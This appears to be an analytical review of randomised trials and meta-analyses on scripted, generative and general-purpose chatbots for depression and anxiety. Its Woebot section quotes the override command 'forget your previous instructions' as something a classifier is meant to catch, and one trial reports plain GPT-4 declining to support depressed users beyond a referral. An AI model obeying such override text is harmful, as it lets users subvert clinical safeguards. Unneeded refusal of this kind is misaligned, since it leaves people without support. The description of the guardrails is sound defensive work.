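Several of the other ten trials are doubtful tests of generative AI. The reviewers label three of the chatbots as hybrids, including Philobot, which used decision trees and retrieved its replies. They count XiaoE as generative, although Sohn and colleagues class it as retrieval-based. For Elomia, a Ukrainian chatbot from 2021, the table lists RoBERTa, a model that interprets text rather than composing it. Another trial consisted of 20 minutes with the companion chatbot Replika. That leaves Therabot and Limbic Care as the only plainly generative therapy chatbots in the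 pool that were tested on people with clinical symptoms.

This mixture also undermines the review's most striking finding. Chatbots that mainly offered company or emotional support had an average effect of 0.77, while "task-oriented" ones had an effect of almost exactly zero. The reviewers suggest that warmth and a sense of relationship explain the difference. But they defined task-oriented chatbots as those that provide information, teach skills or guide exercises. The near-zero average doesn't show that CBT exercises are useless, because that category could include chatbots for surgical consent as well as CBT.

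The number of participants is also inflated. The review gives a total of 6,314 for the 14 trials, but the sample sizes in its own table add up to 2,375. The 6,314 figure is even larger than the review's total of 5,469 for all 26 studies it examined. The reviewers may have counted the same people once for each outcome.

### Selective reporting and developers' stakes

Unlike the reviews of scripted chatbots, this one used a selection model to look for publication bias. Significant results were an estimated 3.5 or so times as likely to be in the pool as other results. Correcting for this should normally lower the average, but the estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.54, with an interval from 0.04 to 1.04. This is probably because the model treated 44 results from only 14 trials as if each came from a separate study. Large differences between the trials could also distort the estimate. The test gives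 some reason to suspect missing trials, but the corrected estimate is unreliable.

The reviewers also registered their plan retrospectively, in September 2025, while revising the paper. By then they knew the results, so registration couldn't prevent them from choosing methods or categories that gave a clearer answer. They share their data and code, so others can check the analysis. They rated five of the 14 trials as being at high risk of bias, nine as raising some concerns and none as low risk.

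Limbic's researchers registered their trial before collecting data, and Cachia and colleagues describe theirs as preregistered. Shoshani and colleagues also describe the Kai trial as preregistered, but ISRCTN does not mark it as prospectively registered. The registry entry dates from 12 May 2025, two days after the enrolment start date it lists and six weeks after the start date in the main paper. A few days' delay would be harmless, but a difference in the primary outcomes matters more. The registry lists substance use as a primary outcome, with a prediction that Kai would reduce it, but the main paper does not include it among the primary outcomes.

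Two papers report on the Kai trial and give slightly different numbers of students. A reviewer who mistakes them for separate trials would count the same students twice.

Most of this evidence comes from people with a stake in the product. Therabot's inventors and Limbic's makers ran the trials of their own products. Shoshani is chief psychologist at Kai.ai, and The Jerusalem Post describes the trial as a collaboration with the platform, although the registry lists no outside funding. Two of the Flourish researchers work for the company behind it and sit on its board, and a third owns shares, but researchers without such ties led the data collection. Slingshot AI employees helped write both Ash papers. The trial of Woebot's generative version (Campellone et al., 2025) came from Woebot Health.

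These researchers did publish disappointing results. The Limbic trial found no difference between Limbic and a PDF, and the Flourish trial found no effect on depression. Their interests may show more in what they emphasise. Limbic's paper emphasises engagement and guided sessions, while the Flourish abstract lists the improvements in well-being but doesn't mention that the trial found no effect on depression, anxiety or stress. Someone who reads only the abstracts would get too favourable a picture of both trials.

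### The case without the scripted trials

Even without evidence from scripted chatbots, trials of generative ones support the modest claim that a generative chatbot built for therapy and monitored by people can reduce depression more than a waitlist does over one to three months. The effect was about 0.6 standard deviations for Therabot and 0.4 for Kai, which is only partly generative. It was smaller and not significant for the two treatments in *Anna vs. Judith*, and Flourish had no detectable effect.

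Therabot's users started with much more severe depression than Kai's, and the Flourish students were mostly well, so the size of the benefit may depend on how much room people have to improve. But the chatbots, countries and lengths of treatment also differed, and four trials are too few to separate these explanations.

The evidence for anxiety is mixed. Kai has the clearest numerical result, in a trial where anxiety rose in both comparison groups. Therabot users also improved more than the waitlist group, but Limbic Care did no better than a workbook, and the two trials from mid-2026 found no clear advantage over no treatment.

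There is little evidence that generative chatbots do better than other inexpensive help. The most direct test compared Limbic Care with workbooks and found similar outcomes, which suggests that a chatbot can hold people's attention for much longer than a workbook without making them feel any better. Generative chatbots may do better with improved models or with patients who would not use a workbook, but nobody has shown this yet.

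None of these products has a second, independent trial that repeats its main result. A company with a new generative chatbot would therefore have to cite Therabot, which has a different model, different training data and a research team monitoring it. Citing Therabot would also assume that results transfer from one product to another. The fact that both products are generative is not enough to show this, just as Woebot being a chatbot is not enough to show that its results transfer to generative models.

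## Comparisons of scripted and generative chatbots

Developers of generative chatbots could still rely on the scripted trials if generative programs do at least as well as scripted ones. Most researchers who have compared the two sort the trials in a meta-analysis by type of chatbot and compare the average effects. Woebot Health instead randomly assigned people to a scripted or a generative version of the same program.

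### Meta-analyses that sort trials by type

Four meta-analyses compared the two types and reached different conclusions:

| Meta-analysis | Outcome | Scripted chatbots | Generative chatbots | Reported difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | distress | 0.52 | 1.24 | significant |
| Feng and colleagues | distress | smaller effects | largest effect (2 trials) | significant |
| Feng and colleagues | depression | largest effect for retrieval-based | not significant | significant |
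| Du and colleagues | depression | 0.27 (8 trials) | 0.41 (3 trials) | not significant |
| Du and colleagues | anxiety | 0.15 (8 trials) | 0.71 (5 trials) | not significant |
| Sohn and colleagues | depression and anxiety | not stated | not significant (8 trials) | not significant |

The result from Li and colleagues is the most favourable to generative chatbots. An effect of 1.24 would be well above the average of 0.77 that Cuijpers and colleagues found for psychotherapy. But the review's main table lists only four randomised trials of generative programs, and none of the programs resembles a current assistant. Elomia ran on GPT-2 and BERT, two early language models, and Emohaa ran on an unspecified version of GPT. Replika used an older type of neural network, and its trial lasted 20 minutes. Other reviewers class the fourth program, XiaoE, as partly or wholly retrieval-based.

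It isn't clear which trials went into the average of 1.24, because Li and colleagues describe ChemoFreeBot, a program for Egyptian women with breast cancer, as generative in the text but as retrieval-based in the table. The discrepancy matters because the ChemoFreeBot and Elomia trials influenced the results more than any others. Without ChemoFreeBot, the overall effect on distress fell from 0.70 to 0.53, and without Elomia it fell to 0.56.

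The significance test Li and colleagues report may not have compared scripted and generative chatbots. A test of the difference between two averages has one numerator degree of freedom, but they report *F*(2, 19), which has two. Their test of three delivery platforms has three instead of the expected two. Software produces this pattern when it tests whether all the averages are zero. If that happened here, the p value of 0.019 shows that at least one type of chatbot reduces distress, but not that generative chatbots reduce it more than scripted ones.

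Feng and colleagues included three trials of generative chatbots, and two of them, again Elomia and Emohaa, measured distress. Generative chatbots had the largest effect on overall distress, followed by retrieval-based and then rule-based ones (p = 0.007). For depression alone, retrieval-based chatbots had the strongest effect, and the generative estimate was large but too imprecise to be statistically significant. Retrieval-based chatbots also did best on psychosomatic symptoms, such as poor sleep and bodily complaints, for which the generative group seems to have included only Emohaa.

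The ranking changes with the outcome, as one would expect from so few trials. Elomia's results were also unusual. When Feng and colleagues removed its trial of 82 students from their analysis of negative mood, heterogeneity (*I*²) dropped from 83% to zero. Elomia therefore strongly influences both reviews that favour generative chatbots.

Gong and colleagues made a similar comparison with more trials, but they did not separate generative chatbots from retrieval-based ones. They compared rule-based chatbots with "AI-based" ones, which they define as programs that use machine learning or language processing to interpret messages and produce replies. Retrieval-based programs also fit this definition. The effect on depression was 0.59 in 13 rule-based trials and 0.52 in 14 AI-based ones. For anxiety, the effects were 0.33 and 0.16. Neither difference was significant.

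Li and colleagues also claim that AI-based chatbots outperform rule-based ones, because their overall effect of 0.70 was larger than the effects of 0.24 to 0.47 in an earlier review of mostly rule-based programs. Gong and colleagues compared the two types within one review, with the same inclusion rules for both, and found no sign of an advantage for AI-based chatbots, which is some evidence against the claim. They still recommend moving from rigid scripts to large language models, mainly to keep users engaged. Users did complain about repetition, so this may be good advice, but the efficacy results don't support it.

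### What the generative group contains

Sohn and colleagues had the largest generative group, with eight trials. They list each one, which makes it possible to see what the average describes:

| Chatbot | Published | Participants | Length | Doubts about the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elomia | 2021 | 82 students in Ukraine | 4 weeks | early language models |
| XiaoNan | 2022 | 83 students in China | 16 weeks | retrieval-based in two other reviews |
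| Emohaa | 2023 | 247 adults in China | 3 weeks | part scripted |
| Philobot | 2024 | 107 adults in China | 4 days | decision trees and retrieved replies |
| Therabot | 2025 | 210 adults in the United States | 4 weeks | none |
| WarmGPT | 2025 | 40 pupils aged 12 to 14 in China | 2 weeks | none |
| Companion bot on Douyin | 2025 | 657 young adults in China | 4 weeks | none |
| Unnamed | 2025 | 124 parents in Hong Kong | 5 months | none |

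The Elomia and XiaoNan trials came out before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Emohaa and Philobot are newer, but part of their output comes from scripts or stored replies. That leaves the four trials from 2025, which range from a two-week test in 40 schoolchildren to a trial of Therabot, which a research team monitored. A clinic can't learn much about any particular program from an average of such different ones.

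The line between the two scripted types, rule-based and retrieval-based, is also unclear. Feng and colleagues found retrieval-based chatbots more effective than rule-based ones, but they classify Woebot as rule-based, while Li and colleagues classify it as retrieval-based.

### Why a split by type is observational

Participants were randomly assigned only within each trial, so a difference in average effect between generative and scripted trials may not be due to the type of chatbot. Each research team chose its own program, participants, control group and length of treatment, and any of these choices could explain the difference. Sohn and colleagues make this point about their own subgroup results.

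Their data show how large the problem could be. Of the eight generative trials, five recruited nonclinical samples, two subclinical and one clinical. The 30 scripted trials that measured depression included nine nonclinical, twelve subclinical and nine clinical samples. The average effects across all trials were 0.07, 0.34 and 0.64 for the three kinds of sample. Now suppose that the type of program makes no difference and only the kind of sample matters. The expected averages are then:

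generative: (5 × 0.07 + 2 × 0.34 + 1 × 0.64) / 8 ≈ 0.21

scripted: (9 × 0.07 + 12 × 0.34 + 9 × 0.64) / 30 ≈ 0.35

The calculation assumes that scripted chatbots work no better than generative ones, yet they would appear to work considerably better. The apparent gap is 0.7 points on the PHQ-9, if the standard deviation is 5. This is only an illustration, because it gives every trial the same weight and the clinical labels are unreliable. But it suggests that who took part in the generative trials may have hidden a real advantage of generative chatbots.

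Other differences could favour generative chatbots. For example, Therabot's control group was a waitlist, which tends to make a treatment look better. A meta-regression could adjust for severity, control group and length together, but eight generative trials are far too few for that.

The trials that Du and colleagues reviewed differ in even more ways. Three of the five generative trials that measured anxiety compared the chatbot with care from counsellors, doctors or nurses, while most of the scripted trials compared it with a book or no treatment. Healthcare staff also delivered the chatbot intervention in those three generative trials. The average effect compared with human care was 0.95, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.31). Chatbots are unlikely to treat anxiety disorders that much better than professionals do, so these trials may have measured something easier to change,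 such as nervousness about a medical procedure.

### A nonsignificant difference is not equivalence

Du and colleagues estimated that generative chatbots reduced depression by 0.095 standard deviations more than scripted ones, with a 95% interval from 0.565 in favour of scripted chatbots to 0.754 in favour of generative ones. If a standard deviation is 5 points on the PHQ-9, scripted chatbots could be up to 2.8 points better, or generative ones up to 3.8 points better. Either difference would be larger than the average benefit of scripted chatbots.

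For anxiety, the estimated advantage of generative chatbots was 0.525, a medium-sized effect by the usual convention. Du and colleagues write that the difference between the two types is "not practically significant", but their data don't support this. A result can be statistically nonsignificant because the difference is tiny or because the trials provide too little information, and here the trials clearly provide too little information. To show that two treatments are about equally good, researchers would need an interval that contains only differences too small to matter.

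The separate results for the two types can also mislead. The estimated effect on depression was larger for generative chatbots than for scripted ones, 0.41 compared with 0.27, but only the scripted effect was significant. The generative effect missed significance because the estimate came from three trials, so this difference does not show that only scripted chatbots work. The three results agreed so closely that Du and colleagues detected no heterogeneity, but three trials provide very little information about how much results vary in general, and the method widens the interval to allow for this.

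Sohn and colleagues also found no significant effect in the generative group, but they interpret this more carefully, attributing it to the small number of trials rather than to a lack of efficacy. Low power is a plausible explanation, but it doesn't make efficacy more likely. The pooled data are compatible with generative chatbots being better than scripted ones, worse or about the same.

Gong and colleagues' comparison is the most precise of these. Their intervals for depression imply a difference roughly between 0.37 in favour of rule-based chatbots and 0.23 in favour of AI-based ones, so a large advantage for AI-based chatbots is unlikely. However, the AI-based group includes retrieval-based chatbots, so this result is not specific to generative ones.

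### One program with and without a language model

Campellone and colleagues' trial, *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, avoided most of these problems. In October 2023, the researchers recruited 160 American adults who had never used Woebot. They randomly assigned 81 to a version of Woebot with generative elements and 79 to a rules-based version. Everyone used the app for two weeks. The researchers excluded people who had attempted suicide in the past year or had a plan or intent to do so, but they didn't require any particular level of depression or anxiety.

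Both versions of Woebot had the same few features. They asked users how they felt and tried to describe their problem back to them. They then led users through an exercise for challenging negative thoughts or, if the users were in a good mood, asked them to name three things they were grateful for. The difference was whether a language model helped interpret the messages and write the replies, so the therapy program, the control group and the kind of participant could not explain a difference in results.

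The trial was also double-blind, meaning neither the participants nor the statistician knew who had which version. Such blinding is almost impossible in a comparison with a waitlist or an ebook.

### The guardrail pipeline

Woebot Health tested 11 language models before the trial and designed the app so that no participant would ever interact with a model directly. In one conversation that Campellone and colleagues quote, a user says that the day was stressful, and then that they feel depressed. A message like this went through the following steps:

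1. A classifier checked it for a clear intent to harm oneself or others, or a reference to having done so recently. If it flagged the message, the app offered a list of helplines and did not send the message to the language model.
2. A second classifier checked whether the message was on topic. The researchers had trained it on Woebot's questions and answers from internal tests. It was meant to accept typing errors such as "maybr" and to catch gibberish, unrelated questions and commands such as "forget your previous instructions". The app steered users who went off topic back to the exercise.
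3. The app put the message into a structured prompt, which made it harder for a user to pass off text as an instruction to the model. The prompt also contained rules that the researchers had written with clinicians. They told the model not to diagnose, give medical advice or use offensive language, even when repeating the user's own words. If the model couldn't answer, it was to apologise and repeat its request.
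4. Microsoft's content filter checked both the prompt and the model's reply for hateful, sexual or violent text and for language about self-harm.
5. The app checked that the reply had the right format and contained no words from a banned list. Only then did the user see it.

In the quoted conversation, the app replied that the stress of the day seemed to have left the user feeling down and asked if that was right. The user answered, "pretty much".

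Before the trial, testers played 42 invented users, each with a life situation, a mood and three negative thoughts, and found no violations of the rules. The trial by Campellone and colleagues tested all the guardrails together, so it can't show whether a simpler system would have done as well. They suggest removing the guardrails one at a time in a future study to find out how much each contributes.

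### Better understanding, the same bond

The two versions performed similarly on most measures:

| Measure | Generative version | Scripted version |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (8 to 32) | 23.5 | 24.0 |
| Bond after three days (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Bond after two weeks (1 to 5) | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Problems described correctly | 286 of 292 (98%) | 178 of 258 (69%) |
| Active days | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| Sessions | 10.7 | 12.7 |
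| Exchanges with the bot | 267 | 342 |
| More comfortable with AI in mental health | 62% | 66% |

The clearest difference was in how often the app described a user's problem correctly, as judged by the user. Two researchers counted the users' answers. The scripted version was wrong almost a third of the time, compared with 2% for the generative version. Campellone and colleagues call this measure empathic listening, but that name overstates what it measures. A language model can rephrase whatever the user has just typed, and people will usually agree with a paraphrase of their own words. The scripted version had to pick a category, so it was much more likely to be wrong.

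Even so, the generative version misunderstood users less often, so if feeling understood strengthens the bond with a chatbot, it should have had a clear advantage, and it didn't. This is limited evidence against the argument that generative chatbots will do better because they build a stronger working alliance. A rough 95% interval for the difference in bond after two weeks runs from −0.3 to 0.3 points on the five-point scale, which leaves room for a modest advantage on either side.

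The scripted version also asked users whether it had understood them correctly, and Woebot Health suggests that asking shows empathy even when the program has guessed wrong. The company also suggests that the exercises were already so refined that a more intelligent program could add little to them. Both explanations are plausible, but the trial tested neither, and the company has an interest in the second because it had spent years writing those exercises.

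People exchanged about 75 fewer messages with the generative version. Campellone and colleagues suggest that it was more efficient because it needed fewer exchanges to understand the problem. They may well be right, since a program that misunderstands people a third of the time has to ask again. But fewer exchanges could also mean that people were less interested. Participants had fewer sessions with the generative version but used it on slightly more days, so the usage data don't show which explanation is right.

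Participants couldn't tell which version they had, so the blinding worked. Woebot Health reports that most people in both groups thought they had the generative one. This explains why 66% of the generative group guessed correctly, compared with 34% of the scripted group. If everyone chose one of the two answers, about 66% of each group guessed "generative", so the guesses were unrelated to the true assignment. Expectations about AI should therefore have affected both groups equally.

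This result also casts some doubt on the idea that people respond better to generative chatbots because the chatbots seem more human. In 2023, most users of a well-written scripted chatbot believed that a model was composing its replies. People who now use ChatGPT every day might notice the difference more easily.

### What reviewers found in 2,207 replies

After the trial, the research team read all 2,207 replies the model had generated. Two people judged each one, and no reply broke the rules against medical advice, diagnosis, offensive language and off-topic answers. The researchers recorded no serious adverse events and no adverse events related to the app.

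Four of the app's replies were flagged as undesirable. Three were in Spanish, to a user who had written in Spanish. The fourth went to someone who had said only that they felt hungover. The app replied that this often comes from drinking too much, and that it "can mean having a good time and creating memories". This reply still counted as a success because it was on topic and contained no diagnosis, medical advice or offensive language, but it could do real harm to someone with a drinking problem. The 100% success rate therefore shows only that the model followed these four rules, which doesn't establish that its replies were safe.

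Even with zero failures in 2,207 replies, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1 in 740. The upper limit is probably higher still, because replies to the same person tend to resemble each other and only 81 people used this version. The reviewers belonged to the study team, and all 15 authors worked for Woebot Health at the time. The data are confidential, so outsiders can't check the ratings.

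The trial also provides little evidence about how the model would respond to someone in danger. The first classifier flagged at least one message from 17 people in the generative group and 13 in the scripted group. The app sensibly kept those messages from the model, so the trial tested the model only on messages that the classifier didn't flag. Campellone and colleagues don't report how many dangerous messages the classifier missed.

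### How far the trial supports transfer

The published paper contains no results for depression or anxiety. Woebot Health had announced earlier that symptoms fell in both groups, with no difference between them, but that the trial was too small to detect one. With about 80 people in each group, it could reliably detect only a difference of roughly 0.44 standard deviations or more. In the trials that Du and colleagues pooled, scripted chatbots lowered depression by an average of 0.27 standard deviations compared with control groups. The generative version could have doubled or eliminated a benefit of that size without producing a difference the trial could reliably detect.

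The trial also tested a very restricted use of a language model. The exercises, their order and the permitted topics were the same as in the scripted version, so the program was a hybrid that stayed close to the tested content. Most of the generative features used text-davinci-003, a 2022 OpenAI model far less capable than current ones. A newer model could hardly improve on 98% at describing problems, but it might do better at the harder task of helping people question their thoughts.

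The trial gives some support for applying evidence from scripted chatbots to hybrids of this kind. Adding a model to a scripted program did not noticeably reduce satisfaction or the bond over two weeks, and nothing in the results suggests that it would undo the benefits of the script. The trial provides much less support for applying that evidence to a generative therapy chatbot in which the model controls when to offer an exercise, and almost none for applying it to a general-purpose assistant. Those programs lack the structure that both versions of Woebot shared, and that structure may be why the two versions performed so similarly.

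Other direct comparisons address parts of this gap. *Designing an LLM-Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People with Depression* (2025) describes a 2024 study that compared retrieval-based and language-model chatbots that delivered positive psychology exercises. The language model had advantages, but the participants came from the general population and had no mental disorders. The researchers also found it hard to control the model in complex therapeutic conversations and proposed combining it with rules, much as Woebot Health had done. The trial by Kuta and colleagues compared a generative therapy chatbot with ChatGPT, so it can show whether therapeutic design matters but not whether generative chatbots do better than scripted ones.

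Sohn and colleagues call for trials that compare the two types with the same session length, frequency and conversational goals. Such trials would isolate the effect of how a program produces its replies. But if generative chatbots help or harm some people by keeping them talking for longer, trials that hold session length constant would miss that effect. A developer choosing which program to offer would learn more by letting people use each one as much as they like and comparing their symptoms afterwards.

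## Trials of general-purpose assistants

Most people who look for support from a chatbot use a general-purpose assistant, not a therapy app. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 33% of 2,028 British adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through assistants such as ChatGPT. These assistants are the systems least like the scripted chatbots in the older trials, because they have no set exercises or topics. Two small trials tested whether general-purpose assistants reduce depression and anxiety, and several much larger ones measured well-being, loneliness and attachment in the general population.

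### ChatGPT against a therapy chatbot

Kuta and colleagues compared ChatGPT, which ran mostly on GPT-4o at the time, with ChatMind, a generative chatbot that uses solution-focused therapy, in which people describe what they want to change and look for a small step towards it. The 147 adults who completed the first questionnaires were not in psychiatric treatment. The researchers asked 44 of them to complete nine sessions with ChatMind over three weeks, and 60 to have nine conversations with ChatGPT over the same period. The other 43 only filled in questionnaires.

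The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with 95% intervals. Positive numbers favour the chatbot named first.

| Measure | ChatMind vs no chatbot | ChatGPT vs no chatbot | ChatMind vs ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 0.47 (0.11 to 0.84) | 0.44 (0.06 to 0.82) | 0.03 (−0.39 to 0.46) |
| Depression and impairment (ODSIS) | 0.25 (−0.15 to 0.66) | 0.12 (−0.26 to 0.50) | 0.13 (−0.25 to 0.51) |
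| Anxiety (GAD-7) | 0.37 (−0.08 to 0.83) | 0.27 (−0.16 to 0.70) | 0.11 (−0.32 to 0.54) |
| Well-being (WHO-5) | 0.12 (−0.26 to 0.51) | 0.20 (−0.17 to 0.56) | −0.07 (−0.44 to 0.29) |

On the PHQ-9, ChatMind users improved by 2.7 points more than the group without a chatbot, and ChatGPT users by 2.5 points more. Whether therapeutic design adds any benefit is unclear, because the interval for the difference between the two chatbots runs from 2.6 points in favour of ChatMind to 2.2 points in favour of ChatGPT. Either chatbot could therefore be better than the other by nearly as much as each was better than no chatbot. A trial would need about 400 people per group to reliably detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations.

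The evidence that using ChatGPT is better than using no chatbot is also fragile. Kuta and colleagues treated this comparison as exploratory and did not correct for testing four outcomes. Their result (p = 0.02) would not have been significant after a standard correction. ChatMind's result was still significant after correction (p = 0.046), but the test was one-tailed, meaning it looked for a difference only in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would roughly double that p value, making the result non-significant.

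Many participants also dropped out. The paper's text implies that 37% missed the final questionnaires, while a table lists dropout as 52%. Participants who liked AI more at the start were more likely to stay, so the final scores overrepresent them.

The researchers told the ChatGPT group to talk to it as if it were an AI therapy chatbot, about whatever was bothering them, for at least ten minutes at a time. The trial therefore tested ChatGPT as a stand-in therapist, and someone who mentions a bad day while asking for help with a spreadsheet may have a very different conversation.

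### The same model with and without supportive instructions

Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues (2025), in *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression*, varied the instructions given to the model. In January 2024, they randomly assigned 60 Afghan women, all proficient in English and most of them students, to three groups of 20. One group chatted for an hour with GPT-4 without special instructions. The second chatted with GPT-4 as a "supportive listener", instructed to use simple, empathetic language, avoid judgement and pushy questions, and not prompt the women to recall trauma. The third group was on a waitlist.

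The outcome was the Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale, which runs from 0 to 42, with higher scores meaning more distress.

| Group | Before | One week after the chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with supportive instructions | 19.65 | 17.05 | −2.60 |
| GPT-4 without them | 17.35 | 20.50 | +3.15 |
| Waitlist | 18.55 | 20.20 | +1.65 |

One pair of replies helps explain the gap. When participants said they felt depressed, plain GPT-4 apologised, said "I'm unable to provide the help that you need", and suggested a mental health professional or someone they trusted. The supportive version also recommended a professional, but it offered to keep talking. A referral alone is not much help in Afghanistan, which had about 0.3 psychologists per 100,000 people in 2016.

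The change scores favour the supportive version over the plain one by 5.75 points (rough 95% interval 2.3 to 9.2). But the trial doesn't show that plain GPT-4 made anyone worse. The waitlist group's scores rose too, and the rough interval for the difference between the plain GPT-4 and waitlist groups runs from 5.0 points worse with GPT-4 to 2.0 points better. The plain group also started with the lowest scores and the supportive group with the highest, so regression to the mean would raise the plain group's scores and lower the supportive group's, as observed.

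Sahab and colleagues calculate an effect size of 1.10 for the supportive version over the plain one. That is larger than the average effect Cuijpers and colleagues found for psychotherapy, which usually takes weeks. An hour of chat is unlikely to have such a large effect, and with only 20 people per group the estimate is probably too high. Neither version kept earlier messages in memory during a session, which also sets them apart from ordinary ChatGPT.

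The results of the two trials seem to conflict on whether a general-purpose model needs special instructions, but both could be right. Kuta and colleagues gave instructions to the users, who then brought their problems to ChatGPT as they would to a therapist. In the Afghan trial, the plain model sometimes declined to help. Instructions may help mainly by getting the model and the user to have a supportive conversation, and a therapy program may add little after that. This explanation is plausible, but the trials also differed in country, model, questionnaire and time spent chatting, and they are far too small to test it.

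### A friendlier model for four weeks

The large trials are much more precise, but they address different questions. Kirk and colleagues wanted to know what happens when a model behaves more like a friend. They used a steering vector, a way of changing a model's behaviour from the inside. As a language model processes text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers trained a vector *v* that shifts these activations towards friendlier, more personal replies, and added a multiple of it while the model was running:

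*h*′ = *h* + λ*v*

Here *h* is the usual activation of the model, Llama-3.1-70B, *h*′ is the changed activation and λ is the dose. At λ = 0, the model behaved normally. At +1 it joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had personal experiences, and at −1 it was cold and formal. Researchers could request the same traits in a prompt, but a steering vector allows finer steps and is harder for users to override by asking the model to behave differently.

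The 2,028 adults in the main trial talked to one of five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to emotional or political topics and to a model with or without memory of earlier chats.

People who had the friendlier versions felt more attached to them. On 100-point scales, they scored 6 points higher than people who had the colder versions on sadness at the end of conversations, and 10 points higher on feeling understood. They were also more interested in AI companionship in future. But their emotional health, a combined score for depression, anxiety and well-being, was no better (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, interval −0.05 to 0.05).

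The friendlier models made people feel understood, but over a month this made no measurable difference to their emotional health. This is fairly strong evidence against a simple version of the argument that generative chatbots will help more because people bond with them. The argument might still hold for patients in treatment, where a bond could help them keep up with difficult exercises.

Everyone in the main trial talked to a chatbot, so the result doesn't show that talking to one is useless. For a baseline, Kirk and colleagues used 1,506 other people from the same recruitment pool, who had a single conversation and returned a month later. People who discussed emotional topics for a month ended up no better than those who had talked once, with a difference of 0.01 standard deviations (−0.04 to 0.07). If the two studies were comparable, this would rule out all but a trivial benefit. However,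 the researchers did not randomly assign people between the studies, and those willing to chat every weekday for a month may differ from those who signed up for one conversation.

In the randomised trial, people who discussed emotional topics finished with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who discussed politics. The political group reportedly improved by 0.09 standard deviations compared with a single chat, with an interval of 0.08 to 0.25. The interval should be centred on the estimate, so at least one of these numbers is probably wrong.

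### One conversation about a personal problem

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, controlled better for the effect of conversation itself. They had 2,302 British adults chat with GPT-4o once for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies.

Two to three weeks later, 76% of the people who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the model's advice. Their well-being was no better than the control group's, with a difference of −0.02 standard deviations (−0.07 to 0.04). Right after the chat, their well-being had been slightly lower, by 0.09 standard deviations, perhaps because the control group had talked about hobbies, a more cheerful topic. About 6% to 8% of participants in every condition went from below to above the screening threshold for depression or anxiety,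 so personal advice didn't noticeably increase the number who got worse.

The 76% figure probably overstates how many people followed the advice, because 60% of the control group also said they had followed the model's advice, although they had only talked about hobbies. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes a test with real money. Participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity, and neither AI nor human advice changed their decisions. Advice about giving away money may be easier to ignore than advice about sleep or a difficult boss, but the contrast is a good reason to be cautious about self-reports.

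Luettgau and colleagues also screened every reply with a classifier and regenerated those it flagged as harmful. They estimate that about 1% of participants would otherwise have seen at least one potentially harmful message. Ordinary users of GPT-4o did not have this extra filter.

### Twenty-eight days of ChatGPT

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a longer trial of ChatGPT, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They analysed data from 981 adults who agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended topics. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, but the main outcomes did not include depression or anxiety.

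On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues point out that every group used a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes. After adjustment for time spent chatting, participants given personal topics were a little lonelier than those given open-ended ones, but a little less dependent on the chatbot.

Heavier users were lonelier and more dependent at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. The researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use, so this finding does not show that ChatGPT caused the difference. Someone whose month was going badly may have talked to the chatbot more.

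Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, report whom participants in the same trial would choose to talk to about personal issues. Participants could choose both AI and humans. In the group with personal topics, the share choosing AI rose from 32% to 43%, while the share choosing a human fell from 83% to 72%. Both shares hardly changed in the non-personal group.

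The researchers assigned the topics at random, so personal conversations probably caused at least some of this shift. But the groups already differed at the start, when 32% of the personal group and 20% of the non-personal group chose AI. Chance would rarely produce such a gap in groups of this size. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled were in the final analysis, so uneven dropout may be responsible. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial preferences, which helps but can't fully restore the balance created by randomisation.

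### Does it help if the assistant knows the user?

An assistant that remembers a user's divorce or insomnia could, in principle, give more useful support than a script that treats every user alike. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested personalization with 992 people who discussed relationships with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the model used summaries of earlier chats, another used answers to a long survey, and a third had no personal information.

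People felt closer to the model over the days, and this increase was the same for all three versions. Personalisation also had no clear effect on how deep or intimate they found the conversations. Akbulut and colleagues did not report effects on depression or anxiety. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, giving the model a memory of earlier chats made no difference to emotional health. Luettgau and colleagues found that giving the model personal details slightly improved well-being at follow-up, by 0.05 standard deviations, but those users did no better than people who had talked about hobbies.

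These studies tested fairly light personalisation over a month at most. Someone who has used the same assistant for a year has given it much more information to use. For now, though, there is little reason to expect personalisation alone to make an assistant a better treatment.

### Why the therapy trials look better

Therabot reduced depression by about 0.6 standard deviations compared with a waitlist, while the large trials of general-purpose models found almost no effect on well-being. The trials compared different things, so the difference in results doesn't show that therapy chatbots work and assistants don't.

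| Trial | Participants | Use of the model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuta and colleagues | 147 adults not in treatment | 9 chats in 3 weeks | no chatbot; therapy chatbot |
| Sahab and colleagues | 60 Afghan women with moderate to poor well-being | 1 hour | waitlist; different instructions |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 British adults | 5–10 minutes each weekday for 4 weeks | warmer or colder model; different topics |
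| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 British adults | one 20-minute chat | chat about hobbies |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults | at least 5 minutes a day for 28 days | different topics; text or voice |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 adults | 15–20 minutes a day for 5 days | model without personal information |

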